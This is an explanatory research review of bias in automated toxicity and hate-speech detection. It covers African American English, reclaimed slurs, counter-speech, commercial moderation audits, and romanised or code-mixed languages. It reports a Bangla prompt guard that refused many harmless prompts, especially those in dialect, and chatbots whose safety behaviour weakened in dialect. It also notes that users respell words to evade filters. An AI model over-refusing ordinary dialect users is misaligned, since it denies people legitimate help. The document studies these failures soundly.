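Prejudice among annotators is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than for missing context. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Participants who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (correlation −0.57). They also rated AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. None of the beliefs measured predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. The study included only five AAE posts, chosen to contain no swearing.

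In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which did contain swearing. Conservative participants rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did. The raters' own race did not affect their ratings of AAE in either study. Perspective's scores for AAE posts agreed slightly more with white raters' ratings than with Black raters', but the difference could be due to chance.

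### The 2025 test of toxic-bert

A more recent test suggests the penalty persists in at least one widely used classifier. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an open model trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. He ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English, all from Blodgett's collection. He reports that the AAE tweets scored 1.8 times higher for toxicity and 8.8 times higher for identity hate, the model's label for attacks on a group.

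| Score | AAE average | Standard English average |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 |
| Obscenity | 0.186 | 0.077 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 |

The ratio for identity hate looks large because the standard English average is close to zero. The AAE average is also low, and a small number of tweets with the n-word could produce much of the difference. The median toxicity score for AAE tweets was about 0.05 and the average was 0.279, so most of them scored low and a minority with very high scores raised the average.

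Ghimire found a higher flag rate for AAE tweets at every threshold between the two extremes. He calls this a false-positive rate, but nobody had labelled the tweets for toxicity, and he acknowledges that he assumed all 20,000 were harmless. A model had assigned each tweet's dialect. Toxic-bert's developers now recommend a newer model, which Ghimire did not test.

### Language models and AAE

Large language models also respond differently to AAE, although recent studies have mostly measured this in tasks other than toxicity detection. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on AAE tweets and their machine translations into standard English. When the models classified each version as positive, negative or neutral, the two versions got different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. All six models favored standard English continuations, even after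 AAE text. Grammar mattered more in this study than in Harris and colleagues' test, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" had the strongest effect.

Dialect can weaken a chatbot's safety behaviour. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models more than 2,000 prompts on gender, race, religion and politics. Each prompt came with a short instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore. The models almost never refused when the instruction was in AAE or Singlish, but their replies were more negative, especially about politics and religion. Refusals increased when a user stated in standard English that he was Black. They used only one invented instruction per dialect, so other wordings might give different results.

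Haq and Saldías also cite earlier research on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often scored them lower. A chatbot trained with such scores may learn to avoid the dialect.

### Arabic, Finnish and other dialects

The evidence for dialects of other languages is thinner and comes mostly from artificial text. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested how three small language models judge toxicity in 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. They took English statements that people had rated for toxicity and converted them into other languages and dialects with translation systems and rule-based programs. The models then rated each version from 1 to 5.

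Faisal and colleagues measured consistency by subtracting from 100% the average gap in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. The three models averaged 96%. In Arabic, the average gap was only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, and two of the three models did best in North Mesopotamian Arabic, not Standard Arabic. Mistral-NeMo had the largest gaps, 12.5 points in Finnish and 14 in Latvian.

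High consistency does not rule out a dialect penalty. If a model flags ten more harmless sentences in a dialect but also ten more harmful ones, its accuracy stays the same and its consistency is perfect. The models were also consistently poor, matching the human ratings only about half the time. Text translated from English also contains few of the insults and friendly vulgarities that speakers of Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic would use. Only the Bengali text was not artificial, because a speaker from Dhaka restated the sentences in their own words.

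*HateDay* measured hate speech detection in Nigerian tweets but compared countries, not dialects. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) covers a variety abbreviated NP, apparently Nigerian Pidgin. Nine of ten language models linked NP with negative adjectives when describing a person as a tenant, and all ten did so for AAE when describing a roommate. Such associations could affect toxicity scores, but the results concern attitudes to speakers, not whether a post is abusive.

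### What the remedies achieve

Telling annotators a tweet's dialect takes little effort. When Sap and colleagues did this in 2019, the share of African American English (AAE) tweets that annotators thought could offend someone fell by about nine percentage points. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much users would benefit.

Recruiting different annotators has worked less well. The classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones, though the rates were only 2.3% and 1.2%. Black and white raters judged AAE posts similarly in the 2021 studies, so recruiting by race may not help much. Sap and colleagues recommend including people who speak AAE or know that its typical words aren't inherently toxic, but the 2021 studies did not test whether such annotators would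 label differently.

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they train a second model to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal numbers, and train the classifier to detect abuse while making that prediction harder. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that their version substantially lowered the false-positive rate for AAE and barely affected hate-speech detection overall. However, according to Harris and colleagues, *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found common debiasing techniques less effective than correcting the training data.

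For large language models, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a remedy called activation steering, which needs no retraining. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations for AAE and for standard English, then added it to the activations while the model was running. This increased the model's preference for continuing AAE text in AAE about twice as much as the best alternative method did. Steering makes the model respond more to the dialect, whereas adversarial training aims for the opposite, so steering's success with continuations may not carry over to toxicity scores.

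Any of these remedies could leave the dialect's speakers less protected from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a filter made less sensitive to a dialect also catches less of the abuse its speakers face. The risk is greatest for abuse written in AAE, such as harassment of Black women or Black gay people by others in their community. Raising the threshold for AAE alone would have little effect on the detection of racist abuse from outsiders who write standard English.

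Harris and colleagues point out that false positives can also hide real abuse in AAE among harmless posts. A better classifier could therefore reduce both false positives and missed abuse, whereas a higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more abuse. Testers can't tell from overall accuracy which has happened, because abuse written in AAE is a small part of most test sets. They would need to report the miss rate for that abuse separately, alongside the false-positive rate for harmless AAE posts.

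## Identity terms, reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

Unbalanced training data can also make a classifier treat the name of a group as evidence of abuse. An early classifier at Jigsaw gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

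The table shows how often some identity terms (neutral words that name a group) appeared in those comments. The last column is an estimate that assumes 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the team's test data.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
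| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

More than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about a tenth of all training comments. The model had so few harmless examples to learn from that it associated the word itself with toxicity. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which may have further raised the score of a five-word sentence.

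The effect on users depends on what a website does with the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments with the word may appear sooner than others.

### Adding harmless examples

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into harmless sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. An unbiased classifier should have similar error rates for every term, so the team added up the differences.

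false-positive difference = sum over all terms of |overall false-positive rate − false-positive rate for the term|

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, with enough for each term to lower its toxic share to the average for comments of the same length. The team assumed that published articles are harmless, so they didn't label the passages. In a check of 1,000, 99.5% were harmless. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

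The targeted passages reduced the false-positive difference by 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, while the random ones raised it slightly to 77.7. The difference for a single term can't exceed 1, so these sums must combine the ten training runs of each model. If so, the average difference fell from roughly 15 to 10 percentage points. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

The remedy takes little work once someone has listed the terms. Template sentences, however, are simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) later introduced a large test set of real comments labelled with the identities they mention. Encyclopaedia articles are also a poor source of reclaimed slurs, which members of an insulted group use among themselves without hostility.

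### HateCheck's paired sentences

Functional tests can show whether a classifier handles such cases. Each test is a set of short written examples that check one ability. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 English tests in *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and eleven contain harmless ones.

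The researchers made each harmless sentence by changing a hateful one as little as possible. For example, they paired "I love immigrants" with "I hate immigrants". They reused many sentences for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five people labelled each sentence, and the team removed those whose label was unclear, which left 3,728. They also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

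HateCheck tested Perspective's identity-attack score, a commercial service called SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT trained on the 2017 and 2018 Twitter datasets that produced so many false alarms for African American English. The table shows the share of sentences each system classified correctly.

| Test | BERT, 2017 data | BERT, 2018 data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
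| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Neutral statements naming a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

All four systems flagged reclaimed uses of slurs at least as often as hateful uses. SiftNinja flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed uses and only half of the hateful ones. The two tests may use different mixes of slurs, which could explain part of the gap, but the systems clearly did not separate friendly uses from hostile ones.

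Accuracy on reclaimed slurs varied widely between words, which the averages don't show. The BERT model trained on the 2017 data classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word correctly but misclassified every reclaimed use of "queer". Annotators had probably labelled many of the n-word tweets in that dataset "offensive", which Röttger and colleagues counted as not hateful. Perspective misclassified every reclaimed use of the n-word.

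The test, run in December 2020 and January 2021, has only 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, covering five words. It is also easier than real moderation, because its sentences make sense without knowing anything about the writer. Passing such a test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

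### Quoted abuse

Counter-speech is speech that quotes or names abuse in order to oppose it. An employee of one of the organisations told Röttger and colleagues that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system flags them for it. Perspective misclassified more than 80% of such sentences in HateCheck. SiftNinja misclassified far fewer, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything. It missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

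These errors are hard to avoid with a method that relies on vocabulary, because a sentence that condemns a hateful statement may contain all of it, with only a few words, such as "no" or "statements like", reversing the meaning. Long quotations can make the problem worse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, notes that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. If a post opens with a long hateful quotation and condemns it afterwards, the score may reflect only the quotation.

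Röttger and colleagues suggest training classifiers on more counter-speech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs, much as Dixon and colleagues did with identity terms. They warn that the extra data might introduce new biases.

### Drag queens' tweets

Friendly insults cause similar errors even without slurs. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. According to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues, Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

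Dias Oliva and colleagues explain this with a concept from linguistics, "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* describes one form in drag queens' backstage conversations. Outsiders could mistake these remarks for real rudeness, but members of the group value them for building a thick skin.

The comparison with white nationalists is better evidence against using a toxicity score to find hate speech than evidence that Perspective failed at its own task. Jigsaw designed Perspective to detect rudeness, and people can express racist views politely. Scores for whole accounts also don't show how many tweets a website would have removed, and other LGBTQ people may not write like prominent performers.

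### The 2025 audit of commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether five commercial moderation services still had these faults, which researchers had known about for years. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The study used four English datasets. ToxiGen and SBIC focus on implicit hate, which contains no slur, swear word or open insult, and ToxiGen's texts are partly machine-generated. HateXplain contains short, explicit posts, and Civil Comments contains longer comments. Each table cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

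| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 44% / 20% | 8% / 8% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 77% / 4% | 58% / 2% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 61% / 10% | 20% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 41% / 9% | 17% / 26% |
| Perspective | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 42% / 21% | 3% / 21% |

The miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half of the texts are hateful, so the published accuracy of 70.3% implies a miss rate of about 54%.

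Even so, Amazon and OpenAI did best overall. Amazon had the highest accuracy on SBIC and Civil Comments, and OpenAI had the highest AUC on the other two datasets. Perspective came close to Amazon on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw published that dataset, which may have given Perspective an advantage.

Some of the errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate in ToxiGen but had an AUC of 0.83, so a lower threshold would catch much more. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, which is close to chance, so no threshold would separate hate from other text well.

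### Errors by group

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using pinned AUC, a measure from Dixon and colleagues. An ordinary AUC does not detect scores that are uniformly too high for one group, so pinned AUC mixes the texts about that group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. The table gives the results for ToxiGen.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
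|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

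OpenAI's service performed about equally well for every group. Google's flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. The average result across the five services was lowest for LGBTQ people on ToxiGen and Civil Comments but highest for them on HateXplain. The ranking of groups therefore depends heavily on the test data.

Differences between groups could also arise because texts about one group are harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore swapped only the identity terms in each sentence. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, had proposed a measure for such comparisons after finding that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight".

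The audit used 34 pairs of terms, one for a minority group and one for a majority group, in 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Most minority terms raised the score. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than "white", which fits the audit's finding that services tend to miss hate against Latino people. Amazon's service had the strongest bias against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's seemed the least biased overall.

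The cause is probably still the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms were labelled hateful, an even higher share than for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts, alongside estimates of how much each word contributed to the score. Neutral statements naming a group made up 15% to 27% of the wrong flags for four of the services but only 6% for Perspective, where Jigsaw had worked on the problem since at least 2017. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% at every service. Reclaimed language made up 10% at OpenAI and none at Google or Perspective. These are shares of each service's mistakes, not error rates, so a low figure may only mean that the datasets contain few such texts.

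The audit says nothing about other languages, and the providers may have changed their models since August 2024.

### Reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish

A recent competition provides data on reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish as well as English. In *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022. The team searched for terms related to homosexuality, mostly from HurtLex, and then for positive words such as "pride" and "rainbow". Five native speakers judged whether each post used the terms in a reclaimed way. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ.

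Nineteen teams entered. The table shows the best F1 scores, averaged over reclaimed and other posts. A system that labelled no post as reclaimed would score between 0.45 and 0.48. Annotator agreement is again measured on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1.

| Language | Reclaimed posts | Annotator agreement | Best F1, post only | Best F1, post and author's biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 346 of 1,811 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
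| Spanish | 221 of 1,461 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| English | 147 of 1,711 | 0.16 | 0.64 | – |

English rarely comes last, but a system can't reliably reproduce labels on which people barely agree. The Italian posts were also easier because the form of the word often indicated whether it was reclaimed. In the test data, "forcio", a respelling of the slur "frocio", was reclaimed in every post that used it. The feminine form "frocia" was reclaimed in 12 posts and not in 3, while the masculine form was reclaimed in 43 and not in 105.

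These scores don't measure how well a system detects abuse. "Not reclaimed" includes neutral uses, such as most posts with the word "trans", so a moderation service would still have to separate neutral posts from hostile ones. Searching for words like "pride" to collect posts may also have taught the systems to look for those words instead of the writer's intention.

### The Arabic case at the Oversight Board

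In 2022 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a similar problem in Arabic. An Instagram account about queer stories in Arab culture had posted pictures of Arabic words used to insult effeminate men. The caption said in Arabic and English that the writer did not condone the insults and wanted to reclaim their power.

After complaints from other users, five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal. The Board ruled that the post should have stayed up, because Meta's rules allowed people to use slurs in an empowering way and to quote them to condemn them or raise awareness. Three of the five moderators got the post wrong even though its caption spelled out the writer's intention, so a filter that only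 matches words would have had little chance of getting it right.

### Who is speaking, and where

The same word can have different meanings in different countries. Friends in Colombia call each other "marica" much as English speakers say "dude", but in Spain the word is usually an insult for gay men. A classifier trained on Spanish posts from many countries may give the word an average toxicity score that is wrong for both Colombia and Spain.

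Within one country, a word's meaning often depends on the speaker. A gay man may describe himself with a word that would be abuse if a stranger shouted it at him. To tell the difference, a moderator would want to know whether the writer belongs to the group, whom the word refers to and how they know each other, but Perspective receives none of this information.

The MultiPRIDE teams could use authors' short biographies in Italian and Spanish, but these helped less than the organisers had expected. In 14 of 22 comparisons, a team's system did worse with the biography than without it, and the largest improvement was 0.03. Many biographies contained only general remarks such as "Music lover".

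*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a more direct approach. One model estimates from a user's posts and biography whether the user is LGBTQ, and another uses this estimate to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. The approach did slightly worse than the organisers' simple baseline in both languages. The main danger is that a service would be guessing its users' sexual orientation, including in countries that punish homosexuality, and better accuracy would not remove that danger. Users could instead declare their orientation voluntarily, but a harasser could make the same declaration.

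### How an exemption can shelter abuse

If a filter exempts reclaimed slurs, people who write abuse can imitate reclaimed use. One hostile Italian post in the MultiPRIDE data combines a slur for gay men with the word for "rainbow", so a filter that treated "rainbow" as a sign of pride might let it through. Members of a group can also use a slur to hurt one another, so proof that a writer belongs to the group would not show that the use is harmless.

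Exempting a word altogether would let through the most abuse. In MultiPRIDE's English test data, an insult for gay men that begins with "f" appears in 48 reclaimed posts and 422 others. Exempting it would let through almost nine other posts for each reclaimed one, although some of those may only discuss the word. The ratio is probably higher on an ordinary service, because MultiPRIDE's organisers searched for posts likely to contain reclaimed slurs.

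A filter that blocks every use of a slur harms the people it is meant to protect, as Röttger and colleagues point out. A service could exempt only posts whose writers apply the slur to themselves or quote it to condemn it, and send posts that use it about someone else to a moderator. Attackers would gain less from this than from an exemption for every use, but it would still depend on moderators recognising reclaimed use.

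## Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

Many people who chat in Hindi, Bangla, Urdu or Arabic type in Latin letters and mix in English. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators who compared Hindi-English sentences in Latin and Devanagari script said Latin letters dominate informal writing. But word lists and labelled examples for these languages are mostly in the native script, so a filter can fail at every step on an ordinary chat message.

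### Guessing the language

*UnityAI-Guard* (Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) uses the message "tu bohot ganda hai, please leave me alone" as a sample input for its toxicity classifiers for Indian languages. The first half is Hindi for "you are very nasty". A typical service guesses the language of a message, sends it to the word list or classifier for that language, splits it into words or tokens, and then matches or scores them.

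Language identification programs mostly rely on short strings of characters. This works well when languages have different scripts, but the script no longer helps when they are all written in Latin letters. Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023), in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, describe IndicLID, a program for 22 Indian languages. If more than half of a text's characters are Latin, IndicLID uses a fast classifier trained on romanised text. If that classifier's confidence is 60% or lower, IndicLID uses a slower one. It identified the language correctly about 98% of the time in native scripts and 80% of the time in Latin letters. It did worst on romanised texts of fewer than ten words, and the example has eight. It also gives each text a single label, and most of its test sentences were clean and written in one language each.

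Closely related languages are especially hard to tell apart. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word for "complete" that Hindi and Urdu share, which people romanise in at least four ways, all found in both languages. Sentences that mix languages are harder still. In *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of model on such sentences and concluded that no current approach was adequate.

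If the program labels the example English, an English classifier receives a polite request and four words that may not have been in its training data. If the label is Hindi, the message may go to a list in Devanagari, and if it is Urdu, to a list in Arabic script. Neither list can match any of the message.

A service could check every message against every list instead of guessing which one applies, but that would flag harmless text. For example, "ganda" means "double" in Indonesian, as in "ganda campuran" (mixed doubles in badminton), and Filipinos say "ang ganda" to call something beautiful.

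### Matching the word

Hindi speakers usually spell "ganda" as गंदा in Devanagari, but the word has no standard spelling in Latin letters. In the spelling lists that Benton and colleagues used for 11 South Asian languages, each word had 2.8 Latin spellings on average. Transliteration programs in their study wrote the Hindi word बंद ("closed") as "band", "bund" and "bnd". The same changes turn गंदा into "ganda", "gunda" and "gnda", and some writers would double the final long vowel. The table assumes that the software handles Devanagari correctly.

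| Word in the text | Entry गंदा | Entry "ganda", whole words | Entry "ganda", substrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| गंदा | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| ganda | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| gandaa | Missed | Missed | Flagged |
| gunda | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| gnda | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| propaganda | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged wrongly |

Adding the missing spellings causes new false alarms. "Gunda" is also a common spelling of the Hindi word for "thug", so the entry would match news about crime. Matching similar spellings is risky too, because the feminine form "gandi" is one letter away from "Gandhi".

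The word "ganda" is often harmless, as in "ganda pani" ("dirty water"), so the list's owner might prefer to block the whole phrase "tu bohot ganda hai". But if each of the four words has three spellings, the phrase has 81. People also respell words deliberately to get past filters, so even a list that covers all the usual spellings goes out of date.

### Tokens and scores

Spelling also affects classifiers, even though they don't need an exact match. A tokeniser with a mostly English vocabulary might split "ganda" into "gan" and "da", and "gunda" into "gun" and "da". The classifier then has to learn each sequence separately. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen cite this weakness as a reason to use models that read characters or bytes.

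Such models can use the string "nda", which all four Latin spellings contain, although "agenda" and "panda" contain it too. The Devanagari spelling shares no characters with the Latin ones, so a model can connect it to them only through the contexts in which the spellings appear.

A service can misread a correct classification. In the sample output that Beniwal and colleagues publish for "tu bohot ganda hai", the label is toxic, the "confidence" is 78.24 and the "toxicity" is 21.76. The two numbers add up to 100, so "toxicity" seems to be the probability that the text is harmless. A service that flagged messages with a "toxicity" above 50 would miss this one. The sample request also specifies that the text is Hindi, and a service would have to identify the language first.

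### From 4,575 tweets to UnityAI-Guard

Bohra, Vijay and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Hindi-English Code-Mixed Social Media Text for Hate Speech Detection*, describe what they believed was the first attempt to detect hate speech in text that mixes Hindi and English. They searched Twitter for hashtags and keywords about politics, protests and riots, then removed tweets written purely in one language. Two bilingual annotators labelled 1,661 of the remaining 4,575 tweets as hateful. Their agreement was 0.98 out of 1, which is surprisingly high for hate speech.

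The researchers picked 177 Hindi and English hate words from these same tweets. A classifier that used only those words was right 64.2% of the time, but labelling every tweet harmless would have been right 63.7% of the time. A classifier that used strings of one to three characters was right 71.6% of the time, and one that used all the features was right 71.7% of the time. The word list therefore added almost nothing, even though it came from the test material.

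UnityAI-Guard is much larger, with 567,651 training texts in six languages. Two native speakers per language, all unpaid student volunteers, checked the 30,000 test texts but not the training texts. The table shows results for the largest of three models, with error rates calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Language | Training texts | F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
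|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72,164 | 0.86 | 18% | 9% |
| Marathi | 38,171 | 0.89 | 13% | 9% |
| Punjabi | 34,345 | 0.81 | 19% | 20% |
| Tamil | 200,000 | 0.79 | 26% | 14% |
| Telugu | 157,591 | 0.87 | 21% | 3% |
| Urdu | 65,380 | 0.88 | 9% | 17% |

More training data did not reliably help. Tamil had the most and scored lowest, while Marathi had the second-least and scored highest. The scores may also be too favourable, because the team automatically labelled texts toxic if they contained certain words. A model can do well on such texts just by learning those words.

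Beniwal and colleagues say they accounted for romanised and mixed text, but they report no separate score for either, so the table can't show how often the classifiers would catch a message like the example.

### Bangla in six forms

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) reports results by script. Hassan and Hossain collected 2,366 chatbot prompts, some harmful and some harmless, in six forms of Bangla: standard, misspelled, regional dialects, romanised, Banglish and code-mixed. Romanised Bangla is written entirely in Latin letters. Banglish is also in Latin letters but includes English nouns, while the code-mixed form puts English nouns into sentences in Bangla script.

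They also built a small guard that blocks prompts before they reach a chatbot. It uses words and strings of three to six characters. The table shows how TigerLLM-1B, a small Bangla chatbot, performed with this guard on the 354 test prompts. Without the guard, the chatbot answered 93% of harmful prompts and refused 2% of harmless ones.

| Form | Harmful prompts in the test | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
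|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41 | 7% | 33% |
| Romanised | 41 | 7% | 27% |
| Banglish | 16 | 13% | 33% |
| Code-mixed | 23 | 13% | 35% |
| Misspelled | 41 | 10% | 43% |
| Dialect | 42 | 7% | 61% |

The differences in the third column amount to one or two prompts. The refusals of dialect are a clearer problem, because 17 of 28 harmless prompts written in a regional dialect would have been refused. The 17 include prompts that the guard only marked for review, which the test treated as blocked.

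Hassan and Hossain also compared their guard with two multilingual ones. Their guard caught 88.5% of harmful prompts, with a false-positive rate of 20.0%. A version of Qwen3Guard caught 55.2%, with a false-positive rate of 13.3%, and a guard from NVIDIA caught 41.7%, with a false-positive rate of 35.6%. Some of these percentages are impossible with the 204 harmful prompts in the full test, but all of them fit a smaller set of 96 harmful and 90 harmless prompts.

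The comparison gives the new guard an advantage, because the guard had trained on prompts from the same collection and its input named each prompt's form, which a live service would have to guess. The romanised, Banglish, code-mixed and misspelled prompts came from applying fixed rules to standard ones, so they lack the variety of real spelling. Such text can be much easier to classify. IndicLID was 96% accurate on sentences romanised by a program, compared with 80% on sentences romanised by people.

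The labels came from the source collections, and at least one is doubtful. One prompt labelled unsafe is only a question about how the chatbot is protected against attempts to extract its instructions.

### Arabic and Urdu in Latin letters

Arabic speakers often write in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters, and digits for sounds that Latin letters don't cover. For example, "habibi" ("my dear") can be written "7abibi". Filters that delete digits or treat them as disguised letters damage such words.

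Researchers have mostly avoided Arabizi. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, reports that dataset makers usually discard text in Latin letters. The review names five datasets that include some Arabizi and three that contain nothing else. Most of the eight are in Algerian Arabic. In *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language*, Boucherit and Abainia (2022) describe one of these, with more than 8,700 Facebook comments in Arabic and Latin script, manually labelled as normal, abusive or offensive. They call their classifiers' results acceptable but say the problem needs more work.

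In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five language models about 4,500 Urdu texts from existing datasets, including 835 in Roman Urdu and 989 that mix Roman Urdu with English. The models labelled each text hateful, offensive or normal, first as written and then in English translation. The share of texts whose label changed ranged from 15.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 31.6% (Qwen2.5 7B). Depending on the model, between 2.4% and 9.9% of texts were labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

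Kara-Isitt and colleagues blame the script, but translation also changes the language, so their comparison can't show that the script is responsible. Nor does it show which label was right when the two differ. The number of changed labels varied with the translator. On 125 of the texts, three of the models changed 12% to 15% of their labels with Google Translate and 19% to 25% with a weaker translation system.

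Better evidence on script comes from a medical task. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five language models on the same health questions in native scripts and in Latin letters. The average F1 score was 5.4 percentage points lower in Latin letters. On real user messages, the loss was often more than 15 points for Nepali. These models were judging how to handle health queries, so the loss may differ for toxicity.

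### Converting to the native script

A service can convert romanised words to the native script and then use its existing lists and classifiers. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) describes a system for Hindi-English text that uses dictionaries to label each word as English or Hindi, then writes the romanised Hindi words in Devanagari. In the example, every spelling of "ganda" would ideally become गंदा, so one list entry would be enough.

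Some spellings are words in both languages, however. People often type the Hindi word में ("in") as "me", so a converter that looks at one word at a time could turn "leave me alone" partly into Hindi. Informal spelling also causes errors. According to *LipiMix* (2026), the leading open converter for Nepali, which was trained on formally romanised text, struggles with "manchey", an informal spelling of the word for "person". Commenters also spell it "manxe".

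Automatic script conversion can be nearly as good as manual conversion. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed languages, cites an experiment in classifying Arabizi texts as positive or negative. The F1 score was 0.76 after automatic conversion to Arabic script and 0.78 after manual conversion. According to the survey, whether to convert the script or translate the text remains unsettled.

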